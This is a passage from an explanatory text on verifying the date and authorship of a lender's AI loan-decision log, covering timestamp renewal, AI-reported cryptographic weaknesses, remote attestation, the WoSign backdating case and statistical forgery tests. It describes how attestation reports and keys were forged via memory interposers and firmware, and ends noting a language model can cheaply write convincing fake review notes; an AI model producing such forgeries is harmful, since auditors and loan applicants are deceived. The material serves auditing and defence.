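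A timestamp token is also a signature. Suppose that by 2031 people can forge signatures made with the algorithm that the lender's timestamp authority used in 2026. A forger could invent a loan review, compute Osei's private key and sign the review, then compute the authority's key and sign a token for 3 March 2026, 14:02:40. The auditor could not tell this token from a genuine one. Forward-secure signatures also fail if they rely on the mathematical problem that has been broken, but the tags of Bellare and Yee do not depend on public-key mathematics.

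The remedy is to timestamp the old evidence again, with a different algorithm, while the old one is still sound. Suppose the lender got a second token in January 2027 that covers the entry, Osei's signature and the first token. The auditor in 2031 can then reason as follows:

1. The second token is valid, so the first existed in January 2027.
2. Nobody could forge the first token's algorithm in January 2027, so the first token is genuine.
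3. The first token covers Osei's signature, so the signature existed on 3 March 2026.

If somebody could already forge the algorithm's signatures in January 2027, step 2 fails, because a late renewal gives a forged token the same protection as a genuine one.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, also called RFC 4998, defines a standard form for such evidence (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007). An archive combines the hashes of many documents in a tree and gets one timestamp for the root. It later renews the evidence in one of two ways.

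An archive uses **timestamp renewal** when a signature algorithm is growing weak or an authority's certificate is about to expire. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one for that hash. It doesn't need to open any documents, so one new timestamp can cover 100,000 loan entries.

**Hash-tree renewal** is for a weakening hash function, and takes more work. The archive has to read every document again, because the old hash may no longer identify it reliably. If *d* is a document, *T* is its existing series of timestamps and H′ is the new hash function, the archive computes

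H′(H′(*d*) ‖ H′(*T*))

for each document, builds a new tree from the results and gets a timestamp for its root. Including *T* ties the new timestamp to the original date.

The auditor then checks that each timestamp was still valid when the archive obtained the next one, and that the latest is valid now. If the archive missed a renewal, the auditor can rely on the evidence only from the following timestamp onward.

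### Why a printed hash may last longer

A hash printed in a newspaper does not depend on a private key that someone could steal or compute. To make a rewritten log match the printed hash, a forger has to find a different input with that same hash. This is much harder than finding any two inputs that share a hash. Researchers published such pairs for MD5, an old hash function, in 2004, but two decades later no one had published a practical way to find an input that matches a given MD5 hash.

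Quantum computers also threaten hashes less than they threaten RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could break outright. For a 256-bit hash, the best known general quantum method would cut the steps needed to find a match from about 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to be practical. A Bitcoin anchor has the same advantage because it also relies on hashes.

The anchor is less useful against an operator who planned ahead. If people can find two inputs with the same hash, the lender could prepare "reviewed" and "refused automatically" versions of a record that share a hash, publish that hash in March, and choose which version to present in September. Archives therefore have to replace hash functions as well, though they usually get more warning.

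### The findings of late 2026

AI systems produced two separate sets of cryptographic findings that came to light within a few days of each other.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's newer standards. NIST adopted both, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that slows down much less than expected as one dimension of the problem grows. The standards fix that dimension at 256 and gain strength in another way. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards.

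The panel expects the attack to improve, but recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. An auditor therefore has no new reason to doubt an ML-DSA signature, though the ML-DSA signatures in a log that must last for decades will also need to be renewed.

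The other findings are unpublished and concern cryptography now in use. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of this cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the owners of sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

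No official has named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that they include 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used in two very common kinds of signature, ECDSA with P-256 and Ed25519. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to look for these curves but not for RSA, and accepted 3,072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 for root keys. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) credits the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi with the reasonable objection that the NSA dropped P-256 from its own approved list about a decade ago, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new attack.

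Other evidence supports Valsorda's inference without confirming it. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was broken. Schneier had no details and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken if an attack on it is faster than it should be, even if the attack still takes too much computation to carry out. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced that it intends Chrome to stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, citing increased urgency but no particular attack. This evidence is enough reason to replace P-256 in new systems, but not to call an existing signature forged.

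### Logs kept for years

For long-lived logs, a weakness in the signatures is a reason to act even while it is still hard to exploit, because an auditor may need to rely on a loan entry's signature in 2033. A web connection doesn't have this problem, because the browser checks the signature while connecting and a forgery next year can't affect a connection made today.

An operator such as the lender can already forge its own entries. A broken algorithm would also let it forge other parties' signatures, such as a timestamp authority's tokens and a witness's signatures on log heads. Those signatures prevent the lender from rewriting March's records in September, so the lender should renew them first.

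The lender can start by listing the algorithm behind each signature, certificate and token that an auditor would need. It can then ask an authority that signs with ML-DSA to timestamp its saved log heads again, together with the old tokens and witness signatures. Valsorda notes that software for ML-DSA is still much less widely available than software for ML-KEM, so the lender may have to settle at first for an authority that uses 3,072-bit RSA or P-384. It should also publish a hash of the whole collection in a newspaper or a blockchain. The lender doesn't need to sign every entry again, but these steps won't help an entry that had no outside evidence in March.

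The renewal has to come before forgery becomes possible, and nobody outside a small group can say when that is. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. int08h asks whether an attack needs only the public key or also a large number of signatures from the same device. This matters especially for logs, because a log may give an attacker thousands of signatures made with one key.

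For now, the risk of such a forgery in an ordinary audit appears small. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was valid but that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre has kept its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to move. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027.

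A March 2026 token signed with P-256 is therefore still good evidence in December 2026. The lender could have forged it only with a method that the AI companies and governments are keeping secret. If the method becomes public, the token will be weak evidence unless somebody has already renewed it.

The lender's switch to ML-DSA does not protect an auditor who still accepts old keys. As Valsorda points out, authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchors remain. If an auditor in 2033 accepts a P-256 root without asking for renewal evidence, a forger can forge a P-256 signature and backdate the record to 2026.

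## Can hardware vouch for the software that signed?

Even if nobody has stolen the signing key and its algorithm is sound, a valid signature on the loan entry shows only that a person or program used the key. The lender's logging program should sign an entry only when a reviewer submits a decision on the review screen. But an administrator could type the entry by hand and send it to the same signing function, or replace the program with one that writes "reviewed by J. Osei" after every refusal.

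Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a machine, can tie a signing key to a particular program. It needs a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor and its memory that shields a program from the machine's other software, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others.

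### From the chip to the key

In AMD's version, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a small separate processor on the chip does the measuring and signing. The lender's administrators cannot see inside it, even with full control of the server's other software. For the lender's logging program the procedure would be:

1. **Measurement.** When the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes its initial contents, including the logging program. The result is the measurement, *M*.
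2. **Key.** The program creates a key pair inside the protected area and keeps the private key there. The public key is *pk*.
3. **Challenge.** The auditor sends *c*, a fresh random number.
4. **Report.** The program passes *pk* and *c* to the chip, which signs a report, *R* = Sign(*M* ‖ *pk* ‖ *c*).
5. **Check.** The auditor follows the certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root, confirms that *R* contains *c*, and compares *M* with the value for the approved logging program.

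If every check passes, the approved program held the private key when it answered the challenge, and the auditor can use *pk* to check log entries. If the program signs only what the review screen submits, an administrator can't get it to sign a log entry they typed themselves. Altering the program to allow this would change its measurement.

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved program contains a back door, the chip will report its measurement without any warning. An independent reviewer therefore has to read the source code, build the program and compute *M* from the result. The measurement may also be incomplete. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which the host inserted code into a protected machine through configuration tables that the measurement leaves out.

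A challenge sent in September shows which program held the key then. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* explains that a correct answer proves only that the chip signed the report after the challenge, and that the values in the report may be much older. The lender will probably have updated the program by September, giving it a new measurement and perhaps a new key. To check the March entry, the auditor needs a report from around March, such as one that a regulator obtained by sending a challenge and then kept.

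### Counters

The program has to save its log outside the protected area, on disks that the lender controls. Its signatures prevent the lender from changing a saved log, but not from restoring an older copy. Suppose the program records at 14:02 that the AI system refused the loan automatically. At 15:00 a manager restores the 14:00 copy and restarts the program, which continues as if the 14:02 entry had never existed. The witnesses won't receive a log head until 18:00, so they can't detect that the entry is missing.

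A monotonic counter, which can only go up, exposes this. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. At each change, the program raises the counter, computes a hash *D* of everything it has saved, and signs H(*D* ‖ *n*), where *n* is the new counter value. When it restarts, it compares the saved *n* with the counter. If the 14:00 copy contains 41 and the counter is at 42, the program rejects the copy.

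The lender could still start a second copy of the program with an empty log and a different counter. That copy would create its own key, so the auditor could notice the switch if someone outside the lender had registered the first key.

Early SGX processors included such counters, but TDX and SEV-SNP do not, so an operator has to add a separate security chip called a TPM, a hardware security module, or an outside counter service. Speed is another problem. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports only 13 increments a second for SGX's counter, and *CRISP* (2024) describes TPM counters as similarly slow and short-lived. At the SGX rate, a program that writes 130 entries a second would have to group ten entries under each increment, and a crash could lose the latest group.

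Administrators sometimes have good reason to restore an old copy, for example after a fault. Burke and colleagues' system, REBOUND, lets them do this when a policy permits it, and logs who restored what and why.

### Clocks

A counter gives the order of events but no date, and many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that on SGX machines the operating system can interrupt the protected program and change the processor's tick counter before the program resumes. TDX and SEV-SNP, however, protect the tick counter from the host. A TPM has a clock, but an attacker can make it run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow.

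Ticks measure only elapsed time, so the program still has to ask an outside server for the date, over a network that the lender controls. It notes when it sent the request (*T₁*) and received the reply (*T₄*), and the server states when it received the request (*T₂*) and replied (*T₃*). The program then corrects its clock by

*θ* = ((*T₂* − *T₁*) + (*T₃* − *T₄*)) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. If the lender holds back the reply for ten minutes, *T₄* rises by ten minutes and *θ* falls by five, so the clock ends up five minutes slow. The program can limit the error by rejecting slow replies, but only if its own measure of elapsed time is reliable.

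With a protected tick counter and signed replies from an honest time server, the lender can no longer choose the date that the program writes. The auditor would then have evidence of the date without a timestamp token, but that evidence would depend on the chip. The lender should still get a token, because it doesn't depend on the chip.

### AI accelerators and Apple's public log

The lender's AI model probably runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs offer confidential computing and sign their own attestation reports, which a checker compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The logging program can collect the GPU's report and send it with the CPU's. From the two reports, a checker can identify the logging program and confirm that a genuine GPU was running in protected mode. To identify the model as well, the logging program would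 have to hash the model's files as it loads them and put that hash in each entry.

The auditor also needs evidence that both reports come from the same machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Once they could also forge the CPU's report, they could run AI software without any protection and still pass the checks for both processors.

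Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024, runs AI models for Apple's devices. According to a list of Apple's commitments reproduced on ComputerBase, the company publishes the measurements of all the service's code in an append-only public log and releases the software itself for outsiders to inspect. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that a user's device will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. If Apple secretly installed a different version, its measurement would not be in the log, and devices would not send data to servers running it.

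In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key would not be enough.

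Apple designed the service for privacy, and its servers are not supposed to retain users' requests, so the service doesn't provide an audit log of what the models did. But the lender could copy Apple's method by publishing every version of its logging program with that version's measurement. In September the auditor could then look up the March measurement and read the matching code.

### Forged attestations

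Researchers have repeatedly shown, on server hardware now in use, that something other than a genuine, properly working chip can sign an attestation report. An auditor who accepts a report assumes this is impossible.

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They placed a device between the processor and the memory, which took physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. They extracted a key from Intel machines that had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", and the key let them sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual puts the attack at about 15 minutes and notes that a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed Intel's check with the same "UpToDate" status.

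On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys that ordinary software was using inside a protected virtual machine. This is at least as serious for audit records, because a lender that did the same to its own logging program could sign any entry with the program's private key. The attestation report from March would be genuine and would still vouch for that key.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The hardware for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work on that attack.

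The makers do not intend their products to resist such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and leaves Intel's position on physical attacks unchanged. Intel told the researchers that no update could fix the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released updates against a different physical attack, on its security processor, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model.

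Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let them forge AMD attestation reports by changing the motherboard's firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors and that it worked every time. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand hostile firmware, so the attack was within AMD's threat model. AMD issued fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. The public advisory appeared a month after the lender's entry, so the auditor would have to ask whether the lender's server had the fix on 3 March.

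Shen and Qin's attack, published in May 2026, extracts a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP. The chip derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version by hashing this secret repeatedly. Older versions get more rounds, so someone who breaks old firmware can't work backwards to a newer version's key. An attacker who has the secret can compute the key for every version and sign reports for firmware that the machine isn't running. An AMD specialist saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. A Milan report that lists the latest firmware is now weak evidence that the machine was running it.

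As with a stolen signing key, the date of the theft matters. If the regulator has held a report since March, someone who extracted the key in the summer could not have forged it, but someone who extracted it in February could have.

### An operator with its own machines

The physical attacks matter most when the suspect owns the server. SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company running the host software may be hostile, but that whoever has physical possession of the machine won't tamper with the hardware. In a cloud data centre these are usually the same company, as Asad and colleagues point out, so the design relies on a potentially hostile company to leave the hardware alone.

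This arrangement suits a bank that worries about its cloud provider's administrators, but it suits the auditor much less if the lender keeps the server in its own building. The lender can then open the case, attach any equipment it likes and take as long as it needs, and the makers have said they don't defend against this. Some hardware is designed to resist attacks by its owner. The IETF gives phones and login security keys as examples of devices whose owners must not be able to extract the attestation key.

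Running the logging program on a rented cloud server would give the auditor better evidence, because the lender would need help from the provider or an insider to reach the hardware. But an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. The engineer at Ritual points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

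*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two remedies. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the cloud provider signs a statement that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to its fleet, and the auditor matches that identifier with the one in the attestation report. Data Center Execution Assurance also checks the host software, but is harder to integrate. Both depend on the provider's inventory being correct. A dishonest provider could take a machine out of the building and keep it in the inventory until the endorsement expires. An endorsement that the lender signed for its own server would add no assurance.

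### What the logger would have shown about 3 March

Suppose the lender had run an approved logging program on a rented server with an endorsement from the cloud provider. Suppose also that the regulator had challenged the program on the morning of 3 March and kept its report, and that the program had used a counter and obtained a timestamp token for the loan entry. If the hardware was sound, the auditor could conclude in September that the approved program signed the entry by 14:02:40, after someone using Osei's login submitted a review. An administrator could not have typed the line into the log, and the manager could not have restored the 14:00 copy without being noticed.

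The auditor would know less about events outside the program, because the program could record only what the lender's other software passed to it. Burke and colleagues warn that an application can omit, reorder or misdescribe its own actions, so they put the recording in a separate monitor that every change must pass through. Such a monitor could show that the loan's status changed, and under whose account.

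But if Osei had clicked the button without opening the file, or a script logged in as Osei had clicked it, the program would have signed the same entry, and the attestation would still have been genuine.

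## How can a fabricated record be detected without an outside timestamp?

Suppose the lender got no timestamp token in March, sent its log heads to nobody and ran no attested program. In September the auditor has a signed loan entry, the log around it, and whatever else survives from the spring. The auditor can still check whether these records are consistent with each other. A forger who invents one record has to make it match every other record from that day, and may not know about all of them.

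A 2016 case shows how much such tests can reveal, although it involved web certificates rather than AI logs. The company first denied the forgery and then admitted it, so the evidence can be compared with its admission.

### WoSign's December certificates

WoSign was a Chinese certification authority that the major browsers trusted. Industry rules banned authorities from issuing new website certificates signed with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day. But *WoSign and StartCom*, a report by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, points out that the authority chooses the start date. An authority could sign a SHA-1 certificate in 2016, date it December 2015, and sell it to a customer whose old equipment accepted nothing newer.

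In June 2016 the security firm Computest was testing an automatic service from StartCom, a certificate authority that WoSign had quietly bought. By changing one number in its request, the firm got a certificate signed by WoSign instead. The certificate used SHA-1 and had a start date of 20 December 2015, according to the firm's report on Mozilla's bug tracker. Computest obtained two such certificates, and its researcher Thijs Alkemade then searched WoSign's published certificates for others.

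Six of the suspect certificates contained signed, timed promises from Certificate Transparency logs. WoSign had to get these before it could sign the final certificates, so none of the six can be older than the promise inside it. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a list of the company's failures, gives these times, all in GMT:

| Website | Start date in the certificate | Time of the log's promise |
|---|---|---|
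| yffsc.com | 19 December 2015, 20:37 | 4 January 2016, 10:11 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015, 08:29 | 5 January 2016, 05:52 |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:48 | 18 January 2016, 05:33 |
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015, 12:02 | 31 December 2015, 10:20 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015, 03:40 | 31 December 2015, 10:24 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:49 | 31 December 2015, 10:30 |

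If the logs' clocks were right, WoSign signed the first three in January, after the ban. It also backdated the other three by more than ten days. But if it signed those on 31 December, the false date gained it nothing, because SHA-1 was still allowed.

A gap between the two times can have an innocent cause. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this grade with embedded promises, and in most of them the gap was under three hours. In the six certificates, it ran from 10 to 28 days. The longest gap among the others was 51 hours, and WoSign attributed the unusually long gaps in that group to a connection fault on 27 July 2016.

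### One Sunday in December

Most of the suspect certificates had no embedded promise, so Mozilla had to look for patterns. WoSign had made 939 SHA-1 certificates, including the first three in the table, from one template with a fixed expiry date. Of these, 860 had start dates from Monday to Friday, 13 on a Saturday and 66 on a Sunday. Four of the Sunday certificates were dated 6 September 2015, an official working day in China. The other 62 were dated 20 December 2015, an ordinary Sunday. That group includes the six in the table and Computest's two.

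The times of day were odd too. Certificates from this template normally had times within Chinese office hours, with a dip at lunch, so Mozilla inferred that an employee approved each one. The times on the 62 certificates were spread over the full 24 hours. Either the dates were false, or staff had worked around the clock on a Sunday to approve a record number of requests.

WoSign's software may have invented the time of day as well as the date. The last three certificates in the table got their promises within ten minutes of each other, yet their stated times are more than eight hours apart. That doesn't fit well with the suggestion in Mozilla's list that the software changed the date and kept the real time.

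WoSign replied that it had checked its daily totals for late December and found nothing unusual on the 20th. But 62 certificates from one template may not stand out in a total for all certificates. An auditor who sorted by GMT would also have spread the cluster over two days, because the certificate for yffsc.com starts on 19 December in GMT but on 20 December in China.

### Sister certificates and log numbers

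Some of the suspect certificates had a counterpart for the same website that used the newer SHA-256 hash. The SHA-256 certificate for congfubao.com was dated 5 January 2016, and its log promise came 17 seconds after the one in the SHA-1 certificate. The simplest explanation is that WoSign issued both on 5 January.

Other pairs were weaker evidence. Mozilla's report used a pair for zlbaba.com to suggest that the backdating had continued until June 2016. Andrew Ayer, a participant in the public discussion, noticed that the two certificates had different public keys, which makes it less likely that the customer ordered them together. Markham (2016), Mozilla's lead investigator, replied in *WoSign and StartCom* that the pairing was "merely a conjecture" about how long the practice had lasted, and that the case did not depend on it. WoSign said that customers had bought a SHA-1 certificate in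 2015 and come back months later for a newer one, which is an ordinary thing to do.

An earlier version of Mozilla's list also used the order of entries in WoSign's own transparency log, which numbered certificates in sequence. The certificates' start dates ran roughly in order up to number 109,149, by which point they had reached 31 December. After that came 64 certificates all dated 20 December (Mozilla's current count for that day is 62). Mozilla concluded that WoSign had issued these certificates after the end of the year and logged them at that time.

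Mozilla later removed this argument from the page. One weakness is that WoSign had uploaded its 2015 certificates in bulk, 101,485 of them according to WoSign (2016), so the log numbers show the order of uploading. That order may well follow the order in WoSign's database, which would make it a useful clue, but it is not an independent record of when WoSign signed each certificate.

### The Tyro certificate

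Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. Its usual supplier, GeoTrust, had issued a SHA-256 replacement in May. On 8 June a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, issued by StartCom and dated 20 December 2015, appeared in a public log.

If that date was right, Tyro had ordered the certificate six months early from a company it had never used, StartCom had issued it while its website was closed for an upgrade, and Tyro had left it unused until its old certificate expired. The certificate also combined StartCom's new style of serial number with an older issuing certificate and WoSign's fixed expiry date. The only other StartCom certificate Mozilla knew of with that combination was also for Tyro.

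Participants in the discussion Markham had opened then found a warning to Tyro's customers, reproduced on a trade blog. It said the replacement certificate would not work on tills running older versions of Windows XP. A company that already held a usable SHA-1 certificate would have had little reason to send that warning. StartCom and WoSign could not have altered the warning, because it was already on other people's websites.

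### From denial to admission

On 16 September 2016 WoSign published what it called its final report on the affair. It admitted to wrongly issuing eight certificates: the six with embedded promises, which it blamed on a bug, and Computest's two. It described nine more as ordinary certificates from the end of December and another 47 as "normal SHA-1 orders". It also quoted an email in which its chief executive told staff on 30 December that the system could issue no SHA-1 certificates after that day, with "NO EXCEPTION", but the email isn't evidence that staff complied.

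Three weeks later the company changed its account. In the new report, as summarised in *WoSign* (Markham, 2016), it admitted to backdating 64 certificates. It had issued some of them deliberately through a pathway created for backdating, and bugs had triggered that pathway for the rest. The 64 included the Tyro certificates, which the chief executive had approved. WoSign announced that he would lose his post.

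The browser makers had by then lost confidence in both companies:

- Firefox stopped trusting their certificates with start dates after 21 October 2016, as Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced. Mozilla also blocked the backdated certificates it had identified.
- Chrome used the same cut-off. For older certificates, Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, added a condition: they had to meet Google's transparency rules or belong to websites already known to be customers.
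- Microsoft set a cut-off of 26 September 2017 for Windows 10 and named backdating among its reasons.
- WoSign also lost the WebTrust seal that showed it had passed its audits, according to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker.

Firefox's cut-off relied on the start date, the same field that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla acknowledged the problem and threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if it found any more backdating.

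Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, WoSign's auditor, because the office failed to detect several problems it should have found. The problems Mozilla listed were certificates that broke industry rules and badly outdated software, so the backdating was not the only reason for the sanction.

### The same tests on a loan entry

The auditor can look for similar contradictions around the lender's entry of 3 March. Each one can have an innocent cause, so the auditor should check for one before accusing anyone.

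Databases usually number their rows in sequence, so an entry's position can be checked against its date. If an entry dated 3 March sits between rows from September, somebody probably added it in September. The mismatch could have an innocent cause, since a branch that lost its connection might have uploaded its March reviews late, or the lender might have moved to a new database that renumbered everything. Either event would affect many entries, including routine ones that nobody had a reason to forge, and would usually leave a record of the import job.

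The content of a record can also show its place in a sequence. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, trained classifiers to tell which of two records about the same loan, patient or machine came later. For mortgage records 6 to 18 months apart, the classifier scored 0.834, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.549 without the fields that count down with time, such as the balance and the remaining term. Scores for ships' tracks and students' online activity were 0.527 and 0.534. Hendel was studying misleading test scores in prediction models, not forgery, but the results suggest that many logs contain little sign of when they were made besides the recorded date. Even a score of 0.834 implies far too many mistakes to accuse anyone of forgery based on a single pair of records.

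A fabricated record may contain something that did not exist on its stated date. A March entry might name a software version released in May, or give Osei a job title from July. StartCom switched to new serial numbers on 18 December 2015, so one of these numbers was plausible on a certificate dated 20 December, but would have been enough to reveal a false date of 10 December. The usual innocent cause is an export program that rewrites old records in the current format. The auditor can check for this by comparing the entry with other March entries from the same export. If they all contain a field that the lender introduced in June, the export is the likely reason.

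**Paired records.** A real review normally leaves records in other systems. The document system logs that Osei opened the file, and the mail system logs a letter to the applicant. The auditor can check whether these records exist and whether the times agree. A mismatch does not always mean forgery. WoSign had 16 pairs of certificates with the same serial number and start times between 1 and 204 seconds apart, which looked as if someone had replaced each original with an altered copy. WoSign explained that when one signing server was slow to answer, its software had sent the request to a second server, and both had signed. Mozilla treated this as a minor fault.

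Repeated values can also have innocent causes. Hospital databases, for example, often fill a missing measurement with the patient's last known value. In Hendel's tests, this step raised a classifier's score from 0.916 to 0.993 at recognising when two records came from the same patient. An auditor should ask how the operator fills gaps before taking copied values as evidence of copied records.

The auditor can check the records against working patterns, such as whether Osei was on leave on 3 March or whether all of Osei's reviews for the month fall within one hour. An unusual time doesn't prove fabrication, because a server set to the wrong time zone can make afternoon work look as if it was done at night, and people do work at weekends. Apart from the 62 certificates, WoSign's template produced 17 with weekend dates, and Mozilla did not accuse the company over any of those.

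**Clock drift.** Computer clocks run slightly fast or slow, and the error can leave a pattern that a forger overlooks. Suppose the lender's review server was 10 seconds ahead of its outside mail provider on 1 March and gained half a second a day. On 3 March it should have been 11 seconds ahead, but an invented review that copied its time from the mail provider's record would show no gap. A genuine record can also break the pattern, because a technician may have reset the clock that morning or a virtual machine's clock may have jumped after a pause. Many servers also correct their clocks continually, which leaves no drift to measure. Some of the times in AI agents' transcripts may themselves be reconstructions, as a later section explains.

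The lender's record can be compared with traces held by others. The applicant has the letter, the mail provider has its delivery record, and a cloud company has a bill for the computing that the review software used. This comparison is the strongest test because the lender can't edit those traces. A missing trace is weaker evidence of fabrication than a contradictory one, since the other party may have deleted its records on schedule.

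### How many honest logs would a test accuse?

Suppose a regulator applies one of these tests to 1,000 lenders' logs, of which 20 contain fabricated reviews. The test flags 90 per cent of the fabricated logs and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

- Fabricated logs flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- Honest logs flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49

The regulator now has 67 suspects, and 49 of them are honest. A flag raises the chance of fabrication from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

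Adding more tests can improve or worsen the results, depending on how the regulator combines them. If it runs six such tests and suspects every log that fails at least one, an honest log has a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, of passing all six. The other 26 per cent means that about 260 honest lenders come under suspicion. If the regulator instead suspects only logs that fail both of two particular tests, it catches about 16 of the 20 fabricated logs and flags only two or three honest ones.

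The second calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, but often they don't. A single database migration can put rows out of order, add new fields to old entries and shift the times by an hour, so an honest lender would fail three tests for one reason. The auditor should look for findings that no single cause would explain together. In WoSign's case, a time-zone error might explain the strange hours, but not an embedded promise dated 28 days after the start date. Nor would that error explain why a payments company warned its customers about a problem it had supposedly solved.

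Tests on single entries cause even more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one honest entry in a thousand will flag about ten in an honest log of 10,000 entries. If an auditor already suspected the loan entry of 3 March, a flag on it is some evidence that it was fabricated. The evidence is much weaker if the auditor starts with the flagged entries and then looks for a motive, because that search will usually find one even in an honest log.

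A strange cluster is also stronger evidence if the auditor chose the test before searching the log, because someone who sorts a log by weekday, hour, employee, template and time zone will eventually find one by chance. Mozilla had a specific date to check, 20 December, from Computest's two certificates before anyone counted how many other certificates had that date.

### The allegations against Delve

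In 2026 critics accused the compliance firm Delve of producing fabricated audit reports. They alleged that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and that the conclusions had been written before the evidence arrived. Delve denies the allegations.

Of the two tests above that bear on claims like these, near-identical text is the weaker sign, because audit reports contain long standard passages and many firms start from a template. An investigator would have to set those passages aside and compare details that should differ between companies, such as the systems examined, the samples drawn, the people interviewed and the faults found. A template is unlikely to explain the same spelling mistake in two unrelated companies' descriptions of their own systems.

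The alleged order of events is more serious, because an auditor's opinion is supposed to follow from the evidence, and a conclusion finished before the evidence existed can't have come from it. This could also have an innocent explanation if software fills in "no exceptions found" as a placeholder and the auditor changes it when the evidence turns out badly. The edit history could show whether that happened. If a fifth of audits normally find some exception, roughly 100 of 494 drafts should have changed after the evidence came in. If none had changed, the firm would have been using the placeholder as its conclusion. An investigator would need to get those histories from a storage provider or the customers, because the accused firm could have altered its own copies.

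### When a language model writes the log

Until recently, a forger who needed a thousand review notes had to write them by hand or copy a few repeatedly. Copying leaves repeated phrases, and tired people fall into habits. A language model can write 10,000 notes, no two of which read alike, at a cost of $15, assuming 150 tokens (word fragments) per note and a price of $10 per million tokens. It can imitate Osei's style from genuine notes and correctly state the applicant's income and the reason for the refusal in each.

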